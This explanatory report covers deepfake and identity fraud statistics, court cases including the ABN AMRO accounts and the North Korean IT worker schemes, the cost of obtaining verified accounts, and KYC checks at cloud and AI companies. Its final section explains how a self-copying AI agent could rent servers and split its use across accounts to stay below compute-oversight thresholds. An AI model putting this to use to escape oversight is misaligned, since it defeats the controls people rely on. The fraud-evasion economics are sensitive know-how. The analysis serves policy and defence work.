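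The lender can count the 900 attempts it detected, but it finds out about the other 100 only if something goes wrong later, so it can't know the total number of attempts. It may also record the €80,000 as ordinary bad debt, as often happens with synthetic identities. Published figures therefore mostly count detected attempts, although companies tend to call them just "attempts".

Group-IB (2026), a cybersecurity company that sells fraud detection, recorded 8,065 deepfake fraud attempts between January and August 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud*, these were all injection attacks on one financial institution's liveness check for loan applications.

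The count includes only attacks that somebody noticed. If a system detects a share d of all attacks, the number it misses is:

missed attacks = detected attacks × (1 − d) / d

The same 8,065 detections could therefore go with very different numbers of successful attacks:

| Share of attacks detected | Attacks detected | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8,065 | 81 |
| 90% | 8,065 | 896 |
| 50% | 8,065 | 8,065 |

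The count also doesn't show how many people were behind the attacks. It averages about 33 a day, which one group with automated software could manage. A fraudster who fails 20 times before giving up adds 20 to the total. The share of applicants who were attackers can't be calculated without the number of genuine loan applications.

Group-IB reports that 80% of the attempts came in the last four months of the period, which means roughly 1,600 attempts from January to April and 6,450 from May to August. Attacks on this institution may have quadrupled, possibly because of one persistent group, or a new detection rule may have started catching attacks that the institution had been missing. The data cover only one institution, so they can't show what was happening elsewhere.

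### A fifth, a fifteenth or a twentieth?

Several organisations have published figures for the share of fraud that involves deepfakes. One figure is from *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025), which announces the annual fraud report of Entrust, a company that sells identity verification. Another is from a survey by Signicat, also an identity company, covered by the technology news site DIGIT. The third is from *AI Deepfakes* (2025), an article by the US bank Citi.

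| Source | Share involving deepfakes | Share of what? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrust | 1 in 5 | Fraud attempts against biometric checks | The company's fraud data |
| DIGIT | 1 in 15 | Digital identity fraud cases | Survey of more than 1,200 fraud decision-makers in the EU and UK |
| Citi | Nearly 5% | All fraud attempts in 2024 | An estimate |

The figures differ partly because they are shares of different totals. By Entrust's count, deepfakes account for a fifth of attacks on biometric checks such as selfies. That total excludes fraud that uses a stolen password or a forged payslip. The figure does not mean that a fifth of all identity fraud, or a fifth of applicants, involves deepfakes.

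Signicat's figures come from a survey, so they are weaker evidence than counted cases. Respondents attributed more than 42% of detected fraud attempts in finance to AI. If the 1 in 15 figure for deepfakes is a share of the same total, they make up less than a sixth of the AI-related attempts. The rest could include phishing emails, and a fraud manager usually can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote one.

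BetaNews' *Deepfake fraud attempts grow over 2,000 percent* reports from the same survey that deepfake fraud attempts rose 2,137% in three years, or about 22-fold. Yet respondents named account takeover, in which a criminal gets into an existing customer's account, as the leading type of fraud, followed by card payment fraud and phishing.

Other headline figures are even harder to use. *Finance companies fight back against AI deepfakes* (Lim, 2025) reports that over 70% of new enrolment attempts at some firms were fake. These may be the worst-affected firms, and a fake enrolment doesn't necessarily involve a deepfake.

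ASIS International, an association of security professionals, forecasts that the number of AI-made documents submitted as genuine will rise by 3,892% in 2026, to about 40 times the 2025 level. Such documents made up 11.9% of deepfake fraud in 2025, so if the forecast is right, they will amount to nearly five times all of that year's deepfake fraud (0.119 × 40 = 4.76). A large rise is believable because image models have improved quickly, but a forecast this precise should come with an explanation of its method.

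### Why detections can rise while fraud falls

Entrust also reports that injection attacks rose by 40% in a year. Deepfaked selfies rose by 58% in 2025, according to SecurityInformed (2025). Better detection alone could produce increases like these, even if successful fraud were falling.

Suppose a company's customers receive 1,000 deepfaked selfies each year. Its software detects 50% of them in the first year and, after an upgrade, 79% in the second. Detections rise by 58%, from 500 to 790, even though the number of attacks hasn't changed and the number that succeed has fallen from 500 to 210.

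A company that gains customers will detect more attacks because it checks more people. Nothing suggests that this explains all of Entrust's increase in detected attacks, and cheaper tools have probably led to more attacks. But companies that sell detection have a reason to publish the growth figure and little reason to publish an estimate of how many attacks they missed.

Payment fraud shows that attempts and successes can move in opposite directions. Bank of Russia's *Countering fraudulent transactions* (2025) gives both for April to June 2025:

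| | Number | Value | Number compared with average of previous four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent transactions that banks blocked | 38.7 million | ₽3.4 trillion | 1.5 times as many |
| Fraudulent transactions that went through | 273,100 | ₽6.3 billion | 8.9% fewer |

About 0.7% of the known attempts succeeded. The amount stolen fell by 15.9%, although the first row alone would give the impression that the problem had become much worse. These figures cover payments, not account openings. A bank usually learns of a stolen payment because the customer complains. The holder of a fraudulent account won't complain, so equivalent figures for identity checks would miss more of the successful attempts.

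### The 47 accounts at ABN AMRO

There are few court cases, but they establish that particular attacks succeeded. The best documented case involves ABN AMRO, one of the largest Dutch banks, which lets people apply from a phone by photographing an identity document and taking a selfie.

DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) describes the trial in Amsterdam. The defendant opened accounts in other people's names with real identity documents. Some came from social media, and others from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam and sent a copy of their passport or identity card when asked to verify their identity.

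The selfies were altered images of his own face. *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, an analysis by the security training company Brightside, explains that he blended his features with the photograph on each document. The resulting image looked enough like the document's owner to pass the automated comparison.

The fraud came to light because one application paired a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man. According to Brightside, the software had accepted the match, but a human reviewer noticed the problem. The bank then investigated and found the other accounts.

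The defendant told the court he knew nothing about the deepfakes. He said he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated videos, and that someone else had produced the images by controlling his computer remotely. But several of the photographs and documents were on his phone, and he had transferred money to some of the accounts.

In June 2026 the court sentenced the man to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended. By then the count had risen to 47 ABN Amro accounts opened with deepfake photos of victims, according to Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026), which carries a Dutch newspaper's report. He had opened them over several months, and criminals had used them for bank helpdesk fraud, in which a caller pretends to work for the victim's bank and persuades them to move money.

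He may have worked with a second man, whom police arrested on 28 October 2026 on suspicion of defrauding a bank, forging identity documents and laundering money, according to Omroep Flevoland's *Almeerder (38) langer vast voor oplichting bank*. The article doesn't name the bank, but it mentions a co-suspect who was sentenced to two and a half years in June, which suggests that this is the same case. It also says that the bank went to the police in May 2025, after an internal investigation found an account opened with a false document.

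This case shows how little we can infer from one of the four numbers about the others. The man succeeded in opening 47 accounts, but we can't calculate a success rate because the reports don't give the number of applications the bank refused. Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026) reports that the court ordered him to pay the bank just over €13,000, or about €280 per account. This covers only compensation to the bank. The people who lost money to callers from a fake helpdesk may have lost far more, and statistics would probably record their losses as helpdesk fraud rather than as a failed identity check.

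Nobody can say which defence would have stopped the man because, as Brightside notes, public reports don't establish whether he uploaded the images or injected them. A better liveness check may well have worked. iProov (2026), which sells such checks, argues that one would have flagged the selfies because the face wasn't real or present, and Brightside also thinks the bank's process was weak on this point.

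DutchNews.nl and Brightside don't report what ABN AMRO changed afterwards. An undated customer page on the bank's website still describes the check as a document scan and a selfie, but a public description probably wouldn't mention new defences.

### A case with a success rate

Brightside reports that in April 2025, Hong Kong police arrested eight people who had used 21 stolen identity cards to make 44 applications for bank accounts. About 30 of the applications, or 68%, succeeded.

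The group's success rate was far above the error rates of the best products in RIVR, the US government test. One of the two liveness systems that met every threshold in that test wrongly accepted 3.3% of attacks (its APCER). At that rate, the group could have expected to open one or two accounts from 44 attempts.

The difference may come from the method as well as the quality of the software. The group merged their own faces into the photographs on the stolen cards, so an ordinary selfie would pass both the face comparison and the liveness check. That would leave document inspection and checks against official records to catch the fraud.

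The 68% can't serve as a general success rate. Police are more likely to investigate a group that has opened many accounts than one that failed every time, so the known cases are unusually successful. The group may also have made applications that police didn't trace. Still, the case shows that a small group often got past real banking checks, which a count of detected attempts couldn't have shown.

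### What public authorities have reported

FinCEN said in a November 2024 alert that banks' reports of suspected deepfakes had increased since 2023, and that criminals had used generative AI to alter or create the photographs on identity documents. It listed warning signs and asked banks to mark future reports with a special term so that it could find them. It did not give the number of cases or estimate how often the documents had worked.

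According to the alert, banks often found AI-made documents when they re-reviewed existing customers' files. Those documents had therefore passed the first check, and the banks would not have counted them as attempts detected at onboarding.

More recent official material often concerns a different use of AI, deceiving customers. The European Banking Authority (2026) warned consumers about cloned voices and deepfake videos, and told them never to share PINs or passwords. In October 2026 the Dutch police described a group that had used AI to make dozens of recorded phone messages in different voices. The police put the losses at €380,000 from about 170 victims in three weeks, or roughly €2,200 each (Politie, *Twee verdachten aangehouden in onderzoek naar nieuwe vorm van bankhelpdeskfraude*, 2026).

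In a similar British case, two men linked to overseas romance fraudsters received 27-month sentences (McGachy, 2026, *Basingstoke man jailed after using deepfake technology to launder money*). The scheme used deepfakes to deceive its victims.

These cases don't show that an identity check failed, so a total for "losses to AI fraud" that includes them overstates the losses deepfakes cause at onboarding. But criminals need somewhere to send the money they steal from customers, and they used the ABN AMRO accounts for this. A failed identity check can therefore contribute to a loss without appearing in the statistics for that loss.

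### Are deepfakes the main threat?

Some people in banking think the danger is already here. Eric Huber, who leads a team at TD Bank that studies attackers, told American Banker that the AI threat is "not hype" (*$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security*). The Dutch and Hong Kong cases support this view, because in each, a few people used altered images to open dozens of accounts. If deepfakes often pass checks, counts of detected fraud will understate how often they are used.

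Others think that cheaper methods still account for most identity fraud, and the published figures support this view. Even in Entrust's figures, four out of five attacks on biometric checks did not use a deepfake. SecurityInformed lists photographs of screens, printouts and masks among the alternatives. Entrust says that physical counterfeits and digital forgeries dominate document fraud.

The threat also depends on the type of firm. Technology Magazine's *Entrust* reports a 67% rate of onboarding fraud attempts at cryptocurrency firms, the highest of any sector. This is presumably the share of the sector's fraud attempts that happen at onboarding, since two-thirds of applicants are unlikely to be fraudulent. In banking and payments, account takeover dominates, and it doesn't require the criminal to pass an onboarding check.

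ABN AMRO's *Criminals target the human behind the digital vault* argues that banks' security is now strong enough to make fraudsters target people instead. A bank has an interest in saying this, and the 47 accounts are a counterexample. But the supply of stolen material is large. ABN AMRO's *One in four Dutch people think they have nothing worth taking* reports that 39% of people in the Netherlands store a copy of an identity document online, where thieves could find it.

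The argument partly depends on treating deepfakes and stolen data as alternatives, but fraudsters often use them together. The man in Amsterdam needed other people's documents before he could make a useful selfie. A statistic that classifies each case as either "deepfake" or "stolen identity" would leave out part of what he did.

There is also a difference between what fraudsters try and what succeeds. Suppose a firm detects 1,000 attacks on its face check, of which 200 are deepfakes and 800 are cheap fakes, the same one-in-five share that Entrust reports. How many it misses depends on how well it detects each kind:

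| | Deepfakes missed | Cheap fakes missed | Deepfakes' share of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 97% of both | 6 | 25 | 20% |
| Detects 85% of deepfakes and 99% of cheap fakes | 35 | 8 | 81% |

Deepfakes could therefore be a small minority of attempts and still account for most of the false faces that get through. The detection rates in the table are invented, but those in the second row are plausible for a real firm, because a printout or screen shown to the camera leaves traces that a good injected deepfake doesn't.

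The available evidence suggests that most attempted identity fraud still relies on cheap methods and stolen data, but it can't establish whether most successfully opened fraudulent accounts do too. Counting attempts or fraudulent accounts also reveals little about real people who sell their own accounts, because they can pass every check using their real identities.

### What data would settle it

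A bank could learn more about how often AI-generated fraud succeeds by rechecking accounts it has already opened. Many banks still have the images customers submitted. ABN AMRO, for example, says it keeps document scans for up to seven years after a customer leaves, and it also keeps selfies. Reviewers could run newer detection software on a random sample of these images, compare suspicious documents with the issuer's records and note how each fraudster managed to open an account.

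The sample would have to be large. In the earlier example of a million applicants, about 1 in 2,900 accepted accounts belonged to an attacker. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 accounts would contain only three or four fraudulent ones, too few to tell whether deepfakes or printouts were more common. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 34. Starting with accounts that the bank later closed for fraud would take less work, but those include only the fraud that somebody noticed, so estimating the rest would still require the random sample.

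Banks can also measure detection directly by having testers submit fakes through the ordinary application process without warning the staff who review them. If the system caught 170 of 200 test deepfakes, its detection rate would be about 85%, and the bank could use the formula above to estimate how many of the criminals' deepfakes it had missed. That estimate would be too low if the criminals' fakes were better than the testers'.

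To compare banks, regulators would need each one to report the same figures for the same period: how many people applied, how many it refused for suspected fraud, how many accounts it later found to be fraudulent, and how much money passed through them. Banks would also need to label each fraudulent account with every method used, so that a stolen passport with a deepfaked selfie counted as both. The Bank of Russia already publishes figures for both blocked attempts and completed thefts in payments. Similar figures for account opening would show whether an increase in detected deepfakes means that more fraudsters are opening accounts or that banks are stopping more of them.

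## What does it cost to obtain a verified account?

An identity check that stops most attempts can still let in an attacker who keeps trying. Each attempt takes time and perhaps another set of stolen details, so the check raises the cost of obtaining a verified account. That cost depends on how often the check misses fraud, how many providers the attacker can choose from, and what a real person would charge to pass the check on the attacker's behalf.

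### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and one attempt has no effect on the next. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Setting this equal to one half gives the number of attempts needed for even odds:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

For small values of p this is roughly 0.7 divided by p.

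In RIVR, the US government test, one of the best liveness systems accepted 3.3% of attacks, and one document system accepted 13.8% of forgeries. If the two checks fail independently, an attacker who has to beat both succeeds 0.46% of the time (3.3% of 13.8%). The last row instead uses the test's best document system, which accepted 0.88% of forgeries.

| What has to get through | Chance per attempt | Attempts for even odds | Attempts for a 90% chance |
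|---|---|---|---|
| False face | 3.3% | 21 | 69 |
| False face and forged document | 0.46% | 152 | 505 |
| False face and forged document, best document system | 0.029% | 2,387 | 7,928 |

These error rates come from laboratory tests in which testers showed fakes to real cameras. The table is therefore an illustration and doesn't predict how well an attacker using injected video would do against a particular bank.

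If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to obtain an account. If an attempt costs c, an account therefore costs c/p on average. At a hypothetical $5 per attempt, that is about $150 in the first row, $1,100 in the second and $17,000 in the third. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes an account ten times as expensive.

### Why attempts aren't independent

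Providers can make repeated attempts harder than the formula implies by linking those that share a device, a face or a network connection, and refusing them all. If a provider blocks an attacker after five attempts, each with a 3.3% chance of success, the attacker has only about a 15% chance of opening an account there. But an attacker who makes five attempts at each of ten such providers has an 81% chance of opening at least one account, unless the providers share information about failed attempts.

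Independence can also fail in the attacker's favour. A 3.3% success rate might mean that every method works about one time in 30. It might also mean that one method in 30 always works and the other 29 never do. The difference matters little for the first account but a great deal for the next nine:

| | Average attempts for one account | Average attempts for ten accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Every method works 1 time in 30 | 30 | 300 |
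| One method in 30 always works | about 16 | about 25 |

In the second case, the attacker searches for the method once and reuses it. Real checks probably fall between the two cases. The man who opened 47 accounts at ABN AMRO used the same technique over several months, which is closer to the second.

Reusing a successful method can also expose an attacker. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) describes a group of North Koreans who take remote jobs at US companies under false identities. The security company CrowdStrike found that the group had reused one disguised device across several jobs. Reuse saves the group effort, but an investigator who recognises the device in one job can look for it in the others.

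Fraudsters also have to replace accounts that get closed. According to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), North Korean IT workers go through bank accounts and other identifiers unusually fast, partly because providers keep banning them. If an account costs $150 and lasts a month, keeping one all year costs $1,800. A provider can therefore raise the annual cost by closing bad accounts sooner, even if its onboarding check doesn't improve.

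### Any account, or a particular one?

An attacker who only needs an account to receive money can choose among many providers and has the best chance at the one with the weakest check. Suppose nine banks each accept 1% of attacks and a tenth accepts 50%. An attacker who knows this has a 50% chance of success with one attempt at the tenth bank. An attacker who needs an account at one of the other nine, perhaps to borrow from it, needs 69 attempts for the same chance.

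If the nine careful banks cut their error rate to 0.1%, an attacker who needs an account at one of them faces 693 attempts instead of 69. An attacker who will take any account is unaffected, because they can apply elsewhere. The average quality of checks across an industry is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to get an account somewhere in it.

Real checks also vary widely, as RIVR showed, and some services have none. Attackers can find the weakest provider by trying several, and a group can share what it learns.

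Choosing an easier provider is a familiar tactic. A Ukrainian broker sold and rented stolen American identities to foreign workers, including North Koreans. According to the US Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income*, he gave his clients access to the US financial system through money transmitters, firms that send payments for customers, so they did not have to open an account in person at a US bank.

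Hiring shows a similar pattern. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) describes workers who got jobs at 309 US companies but generally failed to get them at two government agencies. The release doesn't give the number of applications, so the success rates are unknown, but a rejection from one company mattered little because another would do. The FBI says North Korean teams now pay freelancers to apply by hand for as many jobs as possible.

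An account at the provider with the weakest check may not meet an attacker's needs. The bank with the weakest check may also have low transfer limits, and a computing provider with a weak check may not have as much computing power as the attacker needs. Such an account can still help the attacker as evidence of identity at a stricter provider.

### The price of a phone number

The best academic data on prices cover one of the simplest checks, the code that a website texts to a new user's phone. Sellers offer to receive the code on a number they control, so the buyer can open an account without a phone number of their own.

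*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced an index that tracks the daily price of verifying a fake account across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The index covers commercial platforms as well as social media (University of Cambridge, *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*). Min (2025) reports prices as low as 8 cents in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a 'thriving underground market', study finds*.

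The Cambridge researchers calculated average prices over the year to July 2025:

| Country of the phone number | Average price per verification | Cost of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $32,400 |
| United States | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $800 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. A Japanese number costs about 49 times as much as a British one, so an identity check at the phone company seems to raise the price of fake accounts even on websites that don't check ID themselves. The data don't separate the effect of the ID rules from that of SIM card costs. Even in Japan, the price is low, so it would deter a fraudster who needs one account far less than a spammer who needs 10,000.

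Prices also respond to demand. On two large messaging services, they appeared to rise in countries that were about to hold national elections.

These are best read as prices for accounts verified only by phone number. They would not buy a bank account, because a bank also asks for an identity document and often a face check.

### Paying a real person

Instead of forging a document or a face, an attacker can pay someone who has real ones. There are several ways to do this:

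- A money mule lets someone else move money through their account. Some mules know what they are doing, and others believe they have found an ordinary job.
- A person can rent out their identity by passing checks in their own name and letting someone else use the result.
- A person can open an account honestly, or at least under their real name, and then sell the login. The provider checked the seller and has never seen the buyer.

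Old accounts can be especially useful to fraudsters because a history of genuine activity would pass a check designed to catch recently invented people. The FBI says North Korean workers pay to use Americans' social media and professional networking accounts, which often have years of such activity.

Court records give some idea of what a rented identity costs. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced guilty pleas from three Americans who had lent their identities to IT workers they knew were abroad. The workers used those identities to get jobs at US companies from about September 2019 to November 2022. The three men also kept the employers' laptops at home and helped the workers get through the employers' vetting, and two of them took drug tests for the workers.

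One of the men was a serving soldier. The Record reports that eight companies thought they were hiring him, and that the workers opened bank accounts in his name to receive their pay. He had to forfeit $193,265, the amount the workers had earned under his identity. Townhall (2026) gives the forfeitures for the other two men. The three sums total $1.285 million, which matches the scheme's roughly $1.28 million in wages, so each man probably forfeited the amount earned in his name.

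| | Payment he received (at least) | Wages earned in his name | His share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | $51,397 | $193,265 | 27% |
| Second man | $4,500 | $409,876 | 1.1% |
| Third man | $3,450 | $681,926 | 0.5% |

The third man was paid less than $100 a month if he took part for the whole three years. The payments also covered looking after laptops, so the use of a name and face alone may have cost even less.

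He then had to forfeit almost 200 times what he had been paid. Few people would accept those terms if they expected to be caught, which suggests that the low price depends on helpers underestimating the risk. The FBI says that North Korean teams look for Americans under financial stress and prefer those likely to comply without asking questions. The teams have also threatened violence to stop people from quitting.

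### The North Korean IT workers

The three men were part of a much larger operation. North Korea has thousands of IT workers who get remote jobs at foreign companies, and the FBI estimates that the government keeps 85% to 90% of what they earn. US agencies estimated in 2022 that the workers bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The money helps pay for weapons programmes that international sanctions are meant to cut off from funding.

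A worker in China can't easily pass for an employee in Tennessee without help. The employer mails a laptop to an American address, and a paid helper there keeps it switched on and connected so that the worker can control it from abroad. Investigators call a home with several of these machines a "laptop farm".

In the Arizona case, the helper ran a laptop farm and acted as a money mule. Employers paid wages into her bank accounts, and she sent the money overseas. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a New Jersey case in which the organisers set up shell companies, whose accounts received millions of dollars from employers. The department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* describes two smaller cases, one prosecuted in Tennessee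 and one in Florida.

| Case | Identities | US companies deceived | Money earned | Paid to helpers | Prison sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 68 stolen | 309 | over $17 million | not stated | 102 months |
| New Jersey | at least 80 stolen | over 100 | over $5 million | nearly $700,000 among six people | 108 and 92 months |
| Georgia (the three lenders) | their own | not stated | about $1.28 million | at least $59,000 | 12 months for the soldier |
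| Florida | false and stolen | over 64 | over $943,000 | $89,000 to one man | 18 months |
| Tennessee | 1 stolen | at least 4 | over $250,000 | $15,100 | 18 months |

In the four cases with figures for both payments to helpers and money earned, the known payments were about 5% to 14% of the earnings. They came to at most $7,000 per company in New Jersey, $3,800 in Tennessee and $1,400 in Florida. These prices cover a whole service, including an address and a laptop connection that may last for months. They are thousands of times the price of a phone verification, but small compared with a programmer's salary.

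The Ukrainian broker worked on a larger scale, managing as many as 871 identities and paying people in three states to host computers. He received a 60-month sentence.

Most of these identities were stolen, so the cases don't show that hundreds of people willingly lent their names. An employer's vetting also differs from a bank's onboarding check. But the schemes still needed bank accounts to receive the wages, and they used the helpers' own accounts, shell companies' accounts and accounts opened in other people's names.

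Some workers and helpers used forged documents too. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against four North Koreans accused of stealing over $900,000 in cryptocurrency. Prosecutors said the accounts used to launder it were opened at crypto exchanges with fraudulent Malaysian documents. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports allegations that two Americans helped workers use fake documents to get jobs or verify bank accounts. One group can evidently use both forgery and paid help, and may choose whichever is cheaper for a given check.

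The arrests have made the scheme harder to run but have not ended it. The Justice Department and the FBI began a campaign against American helpers in March 2024, and by May 2026 courts had sentenced eight people in five months for running laptop farms. In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, searches of more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and the seizure of about 187 devices. According to Otto, the indictment alleges that the group held jobs at more than 70 companies and collected about $3 million.

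CrowdStrike, which helped with the investigation, expects closing a laptop farm to have only a limited effect. The FBI says the teams have already adapted by using more farms with fewer laptops in each, so that they lose fewer laptops in a raid.

### What a perfect deepfake detector would change

Even if a bank's software caught every AI-generated face and never rejected an honest customer, it would not stop an applicant who has agreed to open an account for someone else. The document is genuine, the records match, and the face is live and belongs to the document's owner. Every component works correctly, but the check only verifies who the applicant is and doesn't establish who will use the account.

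The FBI says that North Korean teams now pay Americans to appear on camera, verify fraudulent identities and submit fingerprints. It attributes the growing use of these helpers partly to better detection by companies.

Attackers can also use real footage without the person's consent. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) describes hackers who impersonated people in video meetings by playing recordings of them. The hackers stole more than $400 million in cryptocurrency in 18 months. A genuine recording contains no signs of AI generation for a deepfake detector to pick up, although a liveness check with random instructions might expose it. The recordings fooled people in meetings, so the case doesn't show how often they would fool a bank's identity checks.

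An attacker with several ways to get a verified account will use the cheapest. Suppose, using made-up prices, that a fake costs $5 per attempt and a willing person charges $1,000 to open an account. Faking is cheaper as long as more than 0.5% of attempts succeed. Below that rate, better detection of fakes no longer raises the price of an account, because the attacker will pay the person instead. Any real pair of prices would also have a crossover point.

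Good detection is still worth paying for. Software can produce a new face for every application, whereas a real person has only one, and a bank can notice if it appears under different names. Fraudsters also have to find and pay human helpers, who can keep the money or talk to the police. A perfect detector would therefore do most to stop people who need hundreds of accounts or have little money. It would do much less against a state that needs a few dozen good accounts, or anyone else who can hire people, possibly including an AI agent with money.

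## How do cloud and AI companies check who their customers are?

Most cloud and AI companies let a new customer start with an email address, a payment card and perhaps a phone number, so an attacker may not need a forged document or a paid helper to rent computing power or use an AI model. OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, now ask some customers for an identity document and a selfie. In 2024, the US government proposed making cloud providers identify their foreign customers, but that plan appears to have stalled.

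### What a new customer has to show

Requirements differ between companies and change often, but they usually look something like this:

| Type of company | What a new customer usually provides | What limits a new account |
|---|---|---|
| Large cloud provider | Email address, phone number and payment card | Quotas, often with no advanced AI chips until the provider approves a request |
| Small firm renting out GPUs (the chips that run most AI) | Email address, and a card or prepaid balance | The balance and the machines available |
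| AI company selling access through an application programming interface (API) | Email address, often a phone number, and a card or prepaid credit | Spending and usage limits that rise as the customer pays |

An API lets a customer's own software send requests to a model, so one account can handle a large volume of automated work.

These requirements mainly help the company get paid. A payment card is some evidence of identity, because a bank has usually checked the cardholder, but much weaker evidence if it is stolen or prepaid. A phone number is even weaker evidence, because sellers charge only about 26 cents to receive a verification code on a US number for someone else.

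Spending limits reduce the damage one account can do. If a new account can spend $100 a month, someone who wants $5,000 worth of computing in a month needs 50 accounts, and each one gives the provider another chance to notice that the same person controls them.

Large orders get more attention. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that a customer who wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team. The provider may already investigate whether the customer can pay.

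### When OpenAI and Anthropic ask for a document

In April 2025, OpenAI began verifying organisations that use its API. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), someone at the organisation had to show a government-issued ID to unlock advanced models and some other features.

OpenAI now has separate checks for businesses and individuals, and a customer may need one or both. The business check can include a comparison with official registration or tax records, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*. Advertisers need only the business check.

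Anthropic began asking some consumer users for ID in April 2026 and updated its privacy policy to cover the checks from 8 July, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic says in *Identity verification on Claude* that the checks apply to "a few use cases". It may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, or during what it calls routine integrity checks.

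| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may have to verify | Customers who want certain products, models or programmes | Users of certain capabilities, and some users during integrity or compliance checks |
| Individual check | Physical government ID, and a selfie if requested | Physical government ID, and possibly a live selfie |
| Business check | Legal name, address and sometimes a registration number or documents | Legal name, address and registration number, plus an individual's ID |
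| After a failure | The customer keeps any existing access | The user can try again, then contact the company |

OpenAI also occasionally asks ordinary users for ID to confirm that they are eligible to use its services, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

Both companies refuse scans, screenshots and mobile driving licences. Their help pages give no error rates for the checks. Results from RIVR, the US government test, are a poor substitute because performance varied so widely between products.

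OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, which could matter more than how well it inspects documents. If OpenAI enforces this limit well, a fraudster who beats the check once can't reuse the same identity, so getting 1,000 verified accounts would take 1,000 identities.

OpenAI's strictest published checks are for cybersecurity. In April 2026 it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security-related requests from vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to extend its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. The company was shifting its emphasis from restricting what its models could do to verifying who used them.

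This is a sensible way to give defenders better tools, but it makes mistakes in the identity check more harmful, because an attacker who passes gets a more permissive model than ordinary users have.

Since 1 September 2026, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a cryptographic key held on a physical device. Members who don't use one revert to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The passkey makes a verified member's login harder to steal or sell online, though a member could still hand over the device. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Access and divides it into Blue and Red tiers, according to its *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*.

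### A plan to identify the biggest buyers of compute

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require KYC from compute providers, the companies that supply computing power for AI. Their main worries were that Chinese organisations that couldn't legally buy advanced US chips could still rent them through the cloud, and that a developer could train a dangerous model without the government knowing.

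Their scheme would work like this:

1. The provider adds up the operations that a customer's chips perform. It can estimate the total from chip-hours, which it already records for billing.
2. The full checks apply above a threshold, initially about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, a leading model at the time. That training run cost an estimated $50 million. The government would revise the threshold as technology changed.
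3. The provider watches for customers approaching the threshold, for example at 50% and 80% of it. A customer who reaches it without completing the checks loses access.
4. The provider identifies the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, and checks the details with official registers. It also asks what the computing is for and, where relevant, who else will use it.
5. The provider reports customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government. Warning signs could include a place on a sanctions list, close ties to a country of concern, unclear funding or a request for far more computing power than leading models normally need.

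The government could then order the provider to pause or end the customer's access. Egan and Heim see this as an advantage over controls on chip exports, because nobody can recall a chip that has already left the country.

They also recommend real penalties for compute providers that don't comply, and suggest considering rewards for whistleblowers. They draw on the experience of US banks, which largely ignored a duty to report large cash transactions until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Reporting then rose sharply.

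In 2023, Egan and Heim hoped that a new US requirement to report beneficial owners would help expose shell companies, but the requirement no longer applies to companies formed in the United States.

Later proposals still focus on training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes KYC for compute buyers among eleven mechanisms governments could use to halt very large training runs.

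### Why a self-copying agent could stay below the threshold

An AI agent that copies itself to a rented server only needs enough computing power to run its existing model, not to train a new one. Egan and Heim's proposal explicitly excludes running existing models, which AI developers call inference.

The difference in scale is enormous. Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10^25 operations as an example of a threshold for closer scrutiny. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice. The time a customer takes to reach the threshold is:

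time = 10^25 / (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

| Chips rented | Time to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days |
| 100 | about 8 years |
| 8 | about 99 years |

Eight chips can run many of the models that anyone can download. The largest models need more, but even an agent using 100 chips could run for years without reaching the threshold.

A large number of agents could together use as much computing power as a training run. If 1,250 copies of an agent shared one account and used eight chips each, the account would reach the threshold in about a month. If each copy had its own account, every account would stay far below the threshold.

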